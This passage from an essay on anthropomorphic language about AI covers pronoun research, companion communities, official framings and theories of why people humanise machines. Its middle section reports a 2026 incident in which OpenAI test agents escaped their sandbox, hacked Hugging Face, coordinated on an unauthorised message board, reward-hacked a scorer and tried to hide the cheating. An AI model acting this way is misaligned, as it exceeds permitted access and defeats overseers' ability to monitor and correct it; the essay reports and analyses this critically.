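The main source on pronouns is a master's thesis, *Tracing the Humanisation of AI* (de Haan, 2025). De Haan used automated language tools to analyse 3.4 million tweets and 23,000 news articles from 2020 to 2024, and found markedly more wording that humanised AI on Twitter than in the news. Gendered pronouns often appeared as grammatical subjects, and most were male.

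The contrast between Twitter and the news is plausible because reporters have editors and house rules, including the Associated Press's ban on gendered pronouns for AI, while people on Twitter joke and describe their own chats.

The finding about male pronouns needs more caution. De Haan wrote the thesis for a degree in applied data science, and examiners rarely repeat a student's analysis or demand the extra checks that a journal's referees might. The method worries me more. If a tweet reads "Altman showed off ChatGPT today. He thinks it will replace search", a resolver that wrongly links "he" to ChatGPT adds a male pronoun to the count. The best-known people in the AI industry are mostly men, so such mistakes would push the result towards "he", and collecting more tweets would not correct that bias.

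"Mostly male" also describes only the gendered pronouns. If 1,000 tweets said "it", six said "he" and four said "she", most of the gendered pronouns would be male, but 99% of the tweets would say "it". The thesis, especially alongside Wong and Kim's experiments, suggests that English speakers who gender ChatGPT probably choose "he" more often than "she", but how often they gender it at all is unknown.

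### Companions

People who treat a chatbot as a friend or partner use "he" and "she" freely. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. The paper does not count pronouns, but the posts it quotes often use "he" and "she", along with names such as Wren, Toby and Caelan.

Most of these partners do not come from companion apps. ChatGPT and other OpenAI systems accounted for 36.7% of the relationships users mentioned, compared with 1.6% for Replika, a companion app. So the same product can be "it" to an office worker and "he" to someone who has given it a name and a character. One user distinguished "Claude", a helpful assistant, from "Aiden", the husband the same system played.

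Many members combine the pronoun with a denial. "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him," one wrote, and another said of a companion, "I know she's 'just' code". These statements can be consistent, because "he" can refer to a character and "just code" to the program that produces the character's lines. Readers likewise call Sherlock Holmes "he" while knowing that he never existed. The user who asked for a picture based on "what he thinks I'd like" went further and used a mental verb. The community bans discussion of whether AI is sentient, so its posts can't show how many members believe that their companions have minds.

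People who call a chatbot "it" can still describe it as having experiences. *Technically Love* (2026), which covers Reddit posts about romance with AI, quotes a post by a user who feared they had broken a Character.AI character and "traumatized it".

People also write differently about their own chatbot than about chatbots in general. Fabes (2026), in *Me and My Bot*, used several LLMs to classify 5,504 posts from eight companion communities. Emotional language from the user was absent from 85% of posts about bots in general, compared with 33% of posts about the user's own bot. Fabes did not compare what the same person wrote about each, so these figures do not show that individuals contradict themselves.

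Some of the Reddit users describe shifting from "it" to "he" the longer they used a chatbot. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that 10.2% had begun the relationship unintentionally, while using the chatbot for practical work, and 6.5% had deliberately looked for a companion. These accounts can't show whether users generally make this shift, because people who used a chatbot for two years and felt nothing have no reason to post there. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same users over time and record their pronouns.

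In *Digital Companionship* (2025), Replika users averaged 3.85 on a measure of anthropomorphism and ChatGPT users averaged 2.98, a moderate difference. Replika's design may encourage anthropomorphism, or people who are already prone to it may choose Replika.

### What companies say

Amazon has been inconsistent about Alexa even within one sentence. In branding guidelines quoted by Abercrombie and colleagues, it wrote that "Alexa isn't a person, but she has a persona", then denied that this persona had a gender identity. Yet Fortunati, Edwards and colleagues said they avoided gendered pronouns in their research on Alexa partly because Amazon did so in its corporate dealings. Amazon may have changed its practice, or its departments may have differed.

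Apple told developers not to use words like "she" or "him" for Siri, and Google advised them to avoid gendering its assistant. Apple's instruction had little visible effect on customers, who used "she" for 81% of their pronouns for Siri on Reddit. Apple itself had given Siri a woman's name and, in most languages, a female default voice.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, also uses "it", but for a different reason. In January 2026 it published a new version of Claude's constitution, a document that sets out the character and values it wants Claude to have. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, the company writes in the constitution that it uses "it" "in a special sense, reflecting the new kind of entity" that Claude is. It adds that this may not be the correct choice, and that Claude may come to prefer another pronoun. The constitution also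 treats Claude's moral status as an open question. A person who writes "it" may therefore be denying that a chatbot has a mind, leaving the question open or following ordinary English usage.

### Languages in which every noun has a gender

Writers in English choose to call a chatbot "he", but writers in German, French and Russian may only be following grammar, because every noun in those languages has a gender and the pronoun normally matches the noun's gender.

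| Language | Masculine | Feminine | Neuter |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | *der Chatbot* ("chatbot"), pronoun *er* | *die KI* ("AI"), pronoun *sie* | *das Sprachmodell* ("language model"), pronoun *es* |
| French | *le chatbot* ("chatbot"), pronoun *il* | *l'intelligence artificielle* ("artificial intelligence"), pronoun *elle* | No neuter nouns |
| Russian | *chat-bot* ("chatbot"), pronoun *on* | *neyroset* ("neural network"), pronoun *ona* | *prilozheniye* ("app"), pronoun *ono* |

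A German reporter could call Millbrook council's chatbot *er*, *sie* and *es* in one article without changing her view of it, because German pronouns follow the grammatical gender of the noun. If a translator turned her *er* into "he", English readers would see personification that wasn't in the original. In Russian, past-tense verbs also show gender, so the verb in "the chatbot answered" is masculine.

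In these languages, a pronoun is informative mainly when its gender differs from the noun's. If a German writer introduces *der Chatbot* and then calls it *sie*, grammar does not explain the choice, but a female name or voice might. AnthroScore, which compares "he" and "she" with "it", would not work in French, where objects and people take the same pronouns. A French or Russian speaker who tweets in English that "he" gave a wrong answer may be carrying over grammatical gender from their first language rather than personifying the chatbot, which is another reason for caution about de Haan's result.

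A gendered form can still affect readers when its writer meant nothing by it. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) describes a chatbot that answered questions about menstrual health in Roman Urdu, which is Urdu written in Latin letters. The designers had not asked for a female persona, but some Urdu verbs show the speaker's gender, and the chatbot used the feminine form *karungi* for "I will do". One woman had hesitated because she was unsure of the chatbot's gender, and she felt much more comfortable once she took it to be female. Other users still called it a "machine" or a "robot".

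Japanese has several words for "I", some of which sound masculine and others feminine. In *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024), changing ChatGPT's word for "I" was enough to change the gender that Japanese participants perceived. This example concerns how a chatbot speaks rather than what people call it, but it shows why developers can't always leave gender out.

### "Clanker" and "liar"

People who despise chatbots use personal language too. The best-known example is "clanker", an insult for robots that Axios' *Clankers* (2025) traces to a 2005 Star Wars video game. By the summer of 2025 people were applying it to chatbots and automated phone lines. One person complained of needing urgent help from a bank "and a clanker picked up".

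The word "clanker" refers to the noise of metal, so it marks its target as a machine, but people often use it like an ethnic slur. Michigan Public (2025) described a TikTok video with more than 7.7 million views in which a father in 2044 meets his daughter's robot boyfriend and coughs "clanker" into his fist. The joke depends on imagining robots as a despised social group, and other videos in the genre borrow stereotypes about Black people.

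*Enregisterment and AI-Conditioned Pejoratives* (Mütt, 2026), another master's thesis, examined 20 media articles about such words and 118 episodes on Reddit in which people argued about them. Thirteen of the articles called the word a slur outright in the headline but were more hesitant in the text. Five included the linguist Adam Aleksic's point that, paradoxically, using a slur against a machine places it among the beings that a slur can degrade. On Reddit, people often replied that AI can't be the target of a slur because it has no feelings. Others answered that they objected to the speaker's conduct, whatever the machine felt.

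Aleksic's paradox describes the kind of word people are borrowing, not what they believe. The bank customer was probably angry at the bank for not providing a human. Mütt also notes that "clanker" can make a technology sound mechanical and ridiculous, undercutting makers who describe it in human terms. The thesis can't show how common the word is, because Mütt chose discussions for their arguments and left out posts that used such words without comment.

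Hostile comparisons are similarly weak evidence of literal belief. Participants in *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, compared AI to "a wolf in sheep's clothing" and to the Antichrist. The wolf comparison is clearly not meant to describe how the software works.

Calling a chatbot a "liar" is a more definite claim than calling it "she" or a "clanker". Lying is saying something you believe to be false in order to deceive someone, so the word, taken literally, implies that the chatbot has both a belief and an intention. A critic who writes that ChatGPT is a liar and has no idea what it is saying contradicts himself, because a program with no idea what it is saying can't lie, even when it is wrong. No one seems to have counted how often people call chatbots liars.

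## How do officials and public commentators describe AI systems?

How officials describe AI matters more than whether a Reddit user calls a chatbot a liar, because a government can use laws and appointments to change who has to answer for a chatbot's mistakes.

Nobody seems to have counted human-like wording in laws, speeches or policy papers. For governments there are only individual cases, and those that make the news tend to be unusual. The nearest study, *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), covers the wider debate, using computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI, along with 57 interviews with AI professionals. It found descriptions ranging from a passive tool to a humanlike "digital mind", and the professionals used such descriptions partly to work out who was responsible for AI's effects on society.

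### A minister with 83 children

On 11 September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister in his new cabinet. Diella had started that year as a virtual assistant on the government's website for public services. It appears on screen as a woman in traditional Albanian dress. Rama said Diella would take over public tenders and rid them of corruption.

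In October 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama told a conference in Berlin that Diella, his government's AI "minister", was pregnant with 83 children. He meant 83 AI assistants, one for each of his party's members of parliament, which would follow debates and brief members who missed them. He said the children would have their mother's knowledge.

Nobody could take the pregnancy literally, so it is poor evidence that Rama thinks Diella has a mind. His case for the appointment even depends on Diella being a machine, since a program has no relatives to favor and no use for a bribe. But he then described it as having 83 children who would work for the governing party, and a human minister who found her children such jobs would be showing the kind of favoritism Diella was supposed to stop.

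The presidential decree was more sober and made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so the title did not create anyone new to blame.

Some American legislators have opposed treating AI systems as legal persons. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that bar AI from legal personhood. In September 2025 Thaddeus Claggett, a state representative in Ohio, introduced House Bill 469, which would deny AI systems personhood and also declare them non-sentient. The bill would bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as company officers, and would hold the people and firms behind them responsible for the harm they caused.

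Denying personhood is different from denying sentience. A corporation is a legal person even though it feels nothing, while a dog has feelings but is not a legal person. Idaho's law excludes animals from personhood along with AI. To keep companies answerable, a legislature needs only to deny AI personhood. The Ohio bill's clause on sentience would also write a mechanistic dismissal into law. The clause could govern how courts treat AI systems, but it could not settle whether any of them feels anything.

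Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (October 2026). He said decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. His argument against personhood does not depend on whether an AI system has a mind. If a hospital's diagnostic software were a legal person, the hospital could blame the software when a patient died. By the Pope's standard, Diella's title as minister is more worrying than the joke about its pregnancy with 83 children, because a minister answers to parliament.

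### One break-in, two vocabularies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents here are programs that run on LLMs and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Several people described the incident in very different words, although they had much the same evidence.

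OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presented the findings of METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit research groups whose staff had examined the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices. Three days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the story "in plain English" in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026), which went viral.

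| What happened | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues | Patel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents set up a shared message board | They "identified a new way" to pass "notes" | They "started trying to find a way to cheat" | Some "had gotten super desperate" |
| Other agents came across it | "additional agents found the message board" | They "often expressed great excitement" | They "became giddy with excitement" |
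| Agents worked together | "inter-agent communication activity" | "large collective projects" | A "conspiracy" and a "civilization" |

The investigators write that agents "expressed" excitement, and they quote one agent's reasoning text, which begins "OH MY GOD!" Anyone with the transcript can check this claim because it is about text. Patel's word "giddy" goes further by describing how something felt. Reporters rarely go so far, and Nguyen and Wischnewski found no such wording in their news sample. Patel also compares the agent that started the message board to Philip of Macedon and its successor to Alexander the Great. The investigators call the successor "a key coordinator and assigner of tasks".

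But the official reports also use many human-like words for mental activity. OpenAI calls the models' actions "unintended" and "a byproduct" of their attempts to solve the tests, but it also writes that one agent "reasoned" that another might have a file it needed, and "realized" that it could leave a note asking for it. Others "inferred" that Hugging Face might have solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues write that agents researched ways to hide their cheating because they "(incorrectly) believed" that the scoring program would check for it.

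OpenAI's blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), described the agents in even more human terms. Reece (2026) quotes a passage in which the agents rarely "gave up". ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes another about "some agents who 'walked away' from the collective", in which OpenAI used "who" rather than "that".

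Most of the more human words in these documents are in quotation marks, including "gave up", "walked away" and "collective". The marks let a writer use a word without claiming it is accurate, but the reader never learns what the literal alternative would be.

Some of the vocabulary came from the agents, whose messages refer to a "collective". Patel points out that this is "their term, not mine", which is a fair defense of "collective" but not of "civilization". Olson (2026) notes in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that neither report uses the word "civilization". Because developers train LLMs on human writing, an agent will tend to describe its work in human words whether or not they fit. Patel prints one especially thrilled line about the "collective" in curly braces, which the investigators use to mark a paraphrase, so the exact words may not be the agent's.

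### Seth, Krishnan and Kasirzadeh

On 30 August Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex who studies consciousness, called Patel's account "dangerously misleading" in a post on X. *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reprints the core of the post. Seth went through Patel's phrases one at a time, writing that agents do not get excited or experience a week of failure, and that they cannot die because they were never alive. He thought such wording was harmful because it distracts from lax safeguards, leads people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and fuels calls for AI rights.

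Seth's objection is strongest for words about feelings, since an agent's excited text does not establish that it felt anything. But he also rejects "discovered", "assumed" and "figure out", on the grounds that agents are lines of code. By that standard, OpenAI's "realized" and the investigators' "believed" are also wrong. A writer avoiding such words could still report that agents tried to hide their cheating from a check that did not exist, by saying that their reasoning text contained a false statement about the check and that their later actions fitted the statement. This paraphrase keeps the point of the sentence, which suggests that "believed" was acceptable shorthand. The only such paraphrase for "giddy" is the investigators' own, that the agents expressed excitement, and it leaves out the feeling.

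Seth instead says that agents do "what their code tells them to do", as water finds its way down a slope. This is also a metaphor, and it misleads in a different way. Nobody at OpenAI wrote code telling the agents to break into Hugging Face. Their behavior came from training, which is why it surprised the company. The comparison with water also leaves out the notes that the agents left for each other.

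Sriram Krishnan made a similar complaint the same day. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) reproduces the start of Krishnan's post, in which he recommended Patel's account for its timeline but objected to the anthropomorphic language. He wrote that the agents were not civilizations and had no more desires than a CPU thread, a sequence of instructions running on a processor.

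Krishnan was probably not speaking as an official. In early June, a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post, *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026), reported that he was leaving his job as the senior White House policy adviser on AI. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, reported that he would leave at the end of June and that his next project would be an outside institution for AI policy. If he kept to that plan, he had been out of government for two months when he posted.

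Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and AI governance researcher at Google DeepMind, contributed to the same dispute on 28 August, the day before Patel's account appeared. She criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, for describing agents as "suiciding" for the benefit of the swarm. She asked people working on AI safety to stay rigorous and drop "loaded language" such as "self-sacrificing" and "suicide".

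The evidence supports her objection well, and the objection does not depend on whether agents are conscious. In a short summary of the investigation under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that agents recruited "sacrificial" agents to end their runs early so that the others could learn how the scoring worked. But according to the full report, some of the agents that took such risks believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an answer they were not supposed to have. The word "suicide" obscures how little these agents were giving up, as does "sacrifice" to a lesser degree.

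Descriptions of AI systems can also understate what the systems do. Marcus quotes Jared Kubin, a hedge fund investor, who laughed at the word "civilizations" and wrote that the agents "literally just wrote text files and directory names to a shared drive". That describes the medium accurately but leaves out the content of the files and its possible effects.

### What the defenders replied

In an addendum answering his critics, Patel wrote that if he met an alien species that behaved this way, he would not hesitate to call its collective a civilization. He saw no value in refusing to use the language of intention for behavior that is "impossible to make sense of without these concepts", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*. Olson quotes the same sentence with "difficult" instead of "impossible", so either Patel softened the wording or someone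 miscopied it.

The word "difficult" is easier to defend. Olson prefers OpenAI's explanation, which she summarizes as reward hacking (finding unintended ways to score well), extreme persistence on hard tasks and unauthorized communication. That explanation is less dramatic than Patel's, but "persistence" and "communication" are hard to explain without mentioning what the agents were trying to do.

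Henry Shevlin, Google DeepMind's in-house philosopher, warned on 1 September of "parallel dangers of *insufficient* anthropomorphism". He argued that people who think of AI systems only as tools will imagine them as more passive and less intelligent than they are. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon had made a similar point two days earlier, saying that picturing "guys living in computers" will probably prepare people for the future better than the alternative.

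The incident gives Shevlin some support. On 27 June, before the break-in, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were using an internal system as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the agents' communication at the time. Someone who pictured the agents as employees passing notes during an exam might have worried sooner. However, OpenAI does not record how its staff pictured the agents, and the decision could have had more ordinary causes.

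Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, argues that thinking of agents as broadly human-like helps predict what they will do. He reasons that it makes sense of why they formed a hierarchy, worked for the benefit of the group and sometimes argued or refused to cooperate, whereas each of these behaviors would need its own explanation if agents were just programs. He does not think this commits him to any view of their inner life, since people also say that Amazon "wants" something or "is afraid of" a rival even when no individual at Amazon has the feeling.

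This is the best of the replies, but it doesn't justify everything Patel wrote. "Wants" and "believes" are justified if they help a reader predict what an agent will do next. A reader who knows that the agents were looking for help with impossible tasks can already predict that they would use a message board, and calling them "giddy" or "delighted" adds nothing. Goedecke is also mostly explaining behavior he already knew about, which is easier than predicting it.

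A person's employer does not reliably predict how they describe AI. Hurley reports that the writer Jon Stokes thought Google's staff treat AI as a normal technology while Anthropic's anthropomorphize it, but Kasirzadeh and Shevlin both work at Google DeepMind. At OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman insists that the technology is a tool, while Roon recommends imagining guys in computers.

### Critics who use the words they criticize

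Patel's account at least uses human-like wording consistently. People who wrote about him more clearly combined denial with human terms.

Gizmodo's reporter writes that chatbots are as unconscious as a lamp, a point he says he makes repeatedly, but he admits that his own coverage of the hack used "groupthink" and "altruism". He defends such terms as useful metaphors for a popular audience. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) opens by stating that a model's true language is math. Four paragraphs later, its author worries about models "deciding, on their own, to hack into companies".

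Olson's column is the most instructive because she argues against this habit in it. She writes that AI systems have no wants or needs, and she objects to people saying that the agents "wanted" to find an answer key. She borrows the critic Steven Poole's term "unspeak" for descriptions that contain a hidden argument. Yet she writes in her opening sentence that OpenAI's agents "deceived their human overseers". Taken literally, "deceived" implies an intention, as "liar" does.

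Olson, a critic of human-like wording, made a stronger claim with an ordinary verb than the investigators made after reading the transcripts. Greenblatt writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", because most of their trickery was aimed at an automated scorer. Olson does count herself among those who need to watch their language.

### Does human-like wording move the blame?

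Seth's worry that such wording distracts from a company's failures was familiar before the Hugging Face incident. In July 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* sent subscribers a notification about Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old autistic man. Conversations with ChatGPT had convinced him that he had discovered a way to travel faster than light, and he had gone to hospital several times with manic episodes. The newspaper wrote that ChatGPT, "in a stunning moment of self reflection", had "admitted to fueling a man's delusions". The chatbot had produced this admission after Irwin's mother typed "please self-report what went wrong".

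*Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*, an essay published the next day, sets out the argument about displaced blame in full. If a story says ChatGPT admitted a fault, it already has a culprit who has confessed, and readers have less reason to ask what OpenAI did. When a car's brakes fail, no headline says the car apologized, and reporters go to the manufacturer. The company also benefits because a chatbot that can reflect on its mistakes sounds like a more impressive product.

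Another of the essay's examples is an NBC News headline from the same month, "AI chatbot Grok issues apology for antisemitic posts". According to the essay, xAI, the company that built Grok, had posted the statement. If so, the headline was wrong about who apologized, whether or not chatbots have minds.

The *Journal* case is harder because ChatGPT did produce the words, and because the article behind the notification was critical of OpenAI. It quoted Miles Brundage, a former employee, who said that companies had not prioritized correcting chatbots' flattery and that this was "being traded off against shipping new models". The essay credits the reporter with uncovering damning facts. So the newspaper investigated the company even as it wrote that ChatGPT "admitted" something. The wording would have done the most harm among people who saw only the notification.

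Coverage of the Hugging Face incident also combined human-like wording with criticism of OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026) carried an Associated Press story in which OpenAI held two of its models responsible, but the headline attributes that claim to OpenAI rather than stating it as fact. After the technical report came out, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) opened with the signs that the company had "missed and failed to act on". Patel's post accused the agents of a conspiracy but also said that OpenAI "seems to have gotten lazy" about its scoring program.

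Critics could reply that the emphasis still matters. Christian Catalini, an economist quoted by Gizmodo, thought that talk of agents wanting to escape pointed people at "the wrong problem and the wrong solution". He told them to look at financial incentives instead, because AI companies are in a race and security slows them down. Olson makes a related complaint that the word "labs" makes commercial companies sound like scientific institutions. Removing human terms for AI would not fix this, because "labs" flatters the companies without describing the machines as human.

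In *Framing Generative AI*, Lee and Park (2026) systematically analyzed how the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* covered generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. They recorded whom the newspapers held responsible for creating and solving its ethical problems. The newspapers placed responsibility at the level of society more often than at the level of individuals.

This is only a weak test of the argument, because it compares society with individuals, not companies with chatbots. If "society" means everyone, the result suggests another way for a company to escape notice, because blaming everyone does not single out the company. If it includes institutions such as companies and regulators, the papers may have been holding the right people to account. A better test would code each article for its wording and for who is blamed, then check whether the company is discussed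 less in articles with more human-like wording. Hou and colleagues ran an experiment on a separate question, whether readers shift their blame.

### When no person chose the action

Shevlin's warning was a reply to Matthew Kenney, who had written that people avoid anthropomorphizing these systems because anthropomorphism shifts blame "from the company to some abstract entity". Kenney's main point was that OpenAI "built a system that hacked HF", though this wording also describes the system as doing the hacking.

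Agentic wording is accurate for the Hugging Face break-in because no person chose the action. OpenAI's models acted without employees' direction or oversight and, for several days, without their knowledge, according to Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face" wrongly suggests that somebody at OpenAI decided to do so. Hou and colleagues' classification treats a sentence as free of human-like wording only if it describes people using the AI. "OpenAI used AI agents to break into Hugging Face" meets that criterion but is false, because OpenAI was using the agents to measure their skill at hacking when they broke in.

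Saying that the agents broke in does not excuse OpenAI. "The dog bit the postman" is also true, and the owner may still have to pay, particularly if the dog had bitten people before. The case against OpenAI rests on what it did and failed to do beforehand. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company's training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, and that an internal team saw models reach the open internet in late May. Staff let the test continue after the June alert. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A sentence like "OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after the company missed several warnings" can include both the agents' action and the company's responsibility.

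The *Journal*'s notification is flawed for a different reason. No OpenAI employee chose the words that ChatGPT produced for Irwin's mother, so the *Journal* could accurately have written that ChatGPT generated a list of its own mistakes when she asked for one. "Admitted" and "self reflection" imply more than that, and a reply she had requested is poor evidence for those further implications.

Even plain wording that presents Diella as acting can leave out too much. Rama chose to create the minister and give it a role in public tenders, and the decree makes him responsible for how it works. The headline "Diella awards motorway contract" might be true, but readers would also need to know who decided that a program should award such contracts.

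## Why do people use human terms for a thing they say has no mind?

Olson told her readers that AI systems have no wants, yet in the same column she wrote that some of them had "deceived" people. She knew about the problem, so ignorance doesn't explain her wording. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed at least five other explanations. People may describe machines in human terms out of habit, to meet a need, to help them predict the machine, to play along with a character, or as a figure of speech. Different explanations may be right for different people, or for one person at different times. Some of them imply that someone like Olson has made a mistake, and others don't.

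### Politeness to a computer tutor

Habit is one possible explanation, supported by experiments from the 1990s. Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed these experiments in *Machines and Mindlessness* and concluded that people "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers". They meant that people respond to a few familiar cues with a routine learned in other situations, and overlook the details that make the routine inappropriate. A computer that uses words, takes turns and does a job people used to do may provide enough cues to trigger such a routine.

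The best-known experiment, by Nass, Moon and Paul Carney, tested whether people are polite to computers. A student will probably give a kinder answer about a teacher's performance if the teacher asks than if someone else does. The researchers put a computer in the teacher's place. Participants had a tutoring session with it, took a test on what it had taught them, and then rated its performance. Some did this on the same computer, some on an identical one, and some on paper.

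Participants who answered on the computer that had taught them rated it more favorably than those who answered on an identical computer or on paper. The difference between the two computer groups shows that people weren't simply giving kinder answers on a screen than on paper. When asked afterwards, participants denied that they would ever be polite to a computer. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) cite the result as evidence of politeness and note that such responses can occur without conscious awareness.

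People who are polite to a computer are probably not just being polite to its programmers. In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) gave everyone the same session but told some participants that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently, which would be surprising if both had the programmers in mind.

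Nass and Moon also describe people applying gender stereotypes to computers, returning favors to them, and judging that a television set labeled a "specialist" provided better content than one labeled a "generalist." The television result suggests that the habit extends beyond treating machines as people, since a label was enough to trigger it.

If habit is the main cause, people should be most inconsistent when they are busy, and they should withdraw the human wording once someone points it out. Experts should slip too, as David Silver did when he said that AlphaGo "thought it would win". But Nass and Moon studied how people behaved towards computers, not how they wrote about them, so applying their findings to phrases like "ChatGPT knows" requires a further assumption. Politeness to machines may also have become more deliberate since the 1990s. In a YouGov poll, 46% of Americans said that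 people should say "please" and "thank you" to chatbots, and those who act on that view are not being polite mindlessly.

### Knowledge, prediction and company

Habit does little to explain why some people humanize machines more than others, or why the same person does it more on some days. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed three factors to explain this variation in *On seeing human*.

People use human terms partly because everyone has a lifetime's experience of being human, while few know much about how an LLM works, so human explanations come to mind more easily. People also need to understand and predict what other agents will do, and this need should be strongest when something behaves unexpectedly. Finally, people want company, and someone who lacks it may find it in a thing.

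Epley and three colleagues tested the last factor in 2008 by asking people to what extent various gadgets had "a mind of its own", intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. One gadget was Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that "runs away" so its owner has to get up to turn it off. Another was Pillow Mate, a torso-shaped pillow that can give a "hug". Lonelier participants tended to give higher ratings.

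In an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, Epley also describes brain-imaging evidence. When people considered objects, the parts of the brain they use to infer other people's thoughts were active. Epley takes this to suggest that seeing a mind in an object "may not be mere metaphor". However, the same parts could be active when someone who knows Hamlet isn't real wonders why he hesitates.

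This theory predicts that people will be inconsistent across situations, even when their knowledge of LLMs stays the same. A user whose chatbot gives the expected answers has nothing to explain and can say that it is a program. If it then recommends a restaurant that has closed, the same user wants a reason and says that it "got confused". When there is no one else to talk to, the user may feel that it understands.

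The theory fits users better than it fits reporters. Loneliness can hardly explain why a newspaper prints "the chatbot knew", though the need to make sense of strange behavior might. The Hugging Face break-in surprised nearly everyone, and accounts of it described AI agents in some of the most human terms yet.

### The intentional stance

Human terms may also persist because they help people predict what a system will do. In what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, a person treats a system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires such an agent would have in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever makes sense given them. Dennett contrasted this with the design stance, in which a person predicts that a system will behave as designed.

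The design stance works well for an alarm clock but is nearly useless to someone playing chess against a computer, because no human player can trace the millions of positions the program examines. The player does better to assume that the program wants to win and has seen that the rook is undefended.

Some of the wording in the Millbrook item works the same way. A resident who reads that the chatbot "thought the holiday fell on a Friday" can predict that it will give wrong dates for collections around that holiday but not in an ordinary week. The statement that it "generates replies from statistical patterns" is true but does not help the resident make either prediction.

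In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin describes how a user can predict ChatGPT's replies by picturing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and asking what it would believe and want. *People keep anthropomorphizing AI. Here's why* similarly says that a good way to avoid aggression from Microsoft's early Bing chatbot was to think of it as a person and stay off subjects that might provoke it. The article calls anthropomorphizing AI dangerous, but concludes that "don't anthropomorphize AI" is too crude a message.

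The method fails where an LLM differs from a person. Someone who can write a fluent essay on French property law probably knows some French property law, but a chatbot may produce an equally fluent essay about a law that doesn't exist. *The Embodied Hijack* cites research in which people treated fluent output as evidence of understanding, even when the model's results on unfamiliar tasks suggested otherwise. The computer scientist John McCarthy predicted that "ascribing little thoughts to machines" would become increasingly useful. *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers* (Jessica, 2026) quotes his warning that people must also take care not to ascribe properties that the particular machine lacks.

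Philosophers disagree about what successful prediction shows. Dennett held that if we can reliably predict a system's behavior by taking the intentional stance, it has beliefs in the only sense that anything does. On that view, the Millbrook reporter may have been right that the chatbot "thought" something and wrong to deny that it thinks. Jerry Fodor, whom Shevlin discusses, argued that we can predict human behavior so well from beliefs and desires because they are real structures in the brain. If the method worked equally well on LLMs, we would have a reason to look for similar structures in them. Others regard the beliefs of a chess program as a convenient fiction, which would let the reporter use the word "thought" and still deny that the chatbot thinks.

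### Robots as characters

In *On depicting social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) defend their proposal that people treat social robots, which are built to interact with people, as depictions of characters. On this view, people separate the machinery from the character it portrays, much as an audience separates a glove puppet from the crocodile it plays. The owner of a humanoid robot is talking about the machine when she says that its battery is low, and about the character when she says that it is shy. She can therefore deny that the machine has feelings and still describe the character's feelings without contradicting herself.

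People can have real emotions about characters they know to be invented. Clark and Fischer cite research in which students cried at a clip from the film *Steel Magnolias*, and Clark admits to shouting "Watch out!" at characters in televised crime films. But theatergoers don't call for help when Hamlet stabs Polonius. People can also switch quickly between seeing a robot as a character and seeing it as a machine. When it stops moving, they have to decide whether the character fell asleep or the battery died, and they may change their minds a minute later.

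Philosophers have extended the idea to chatbots, which have a character of sorts but no body. Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that a chatbot's outputs are "literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful", and that people can still learn about the world from them, somewhat as they do from scientific instruments. Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt* describes the work of Tom Roberts of the University of Exeter, who thinks make-believe explains why people grow fond of a chatbot but have few qualms about wiping its memory.

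Roberts's argument is philosophical, not a survey of users, and some users do have qualms, evidently including the one who feared having "traumatized" a Character.AI character. People might also lack guilt for reasons other than pretense. Many people swat flies without guilt, though they know flies are alive. Clark and Fischer quote two critics, Friedman and Tasimi, who suggest that people might see robots as genuine agents with limited minds and limited moral worth.

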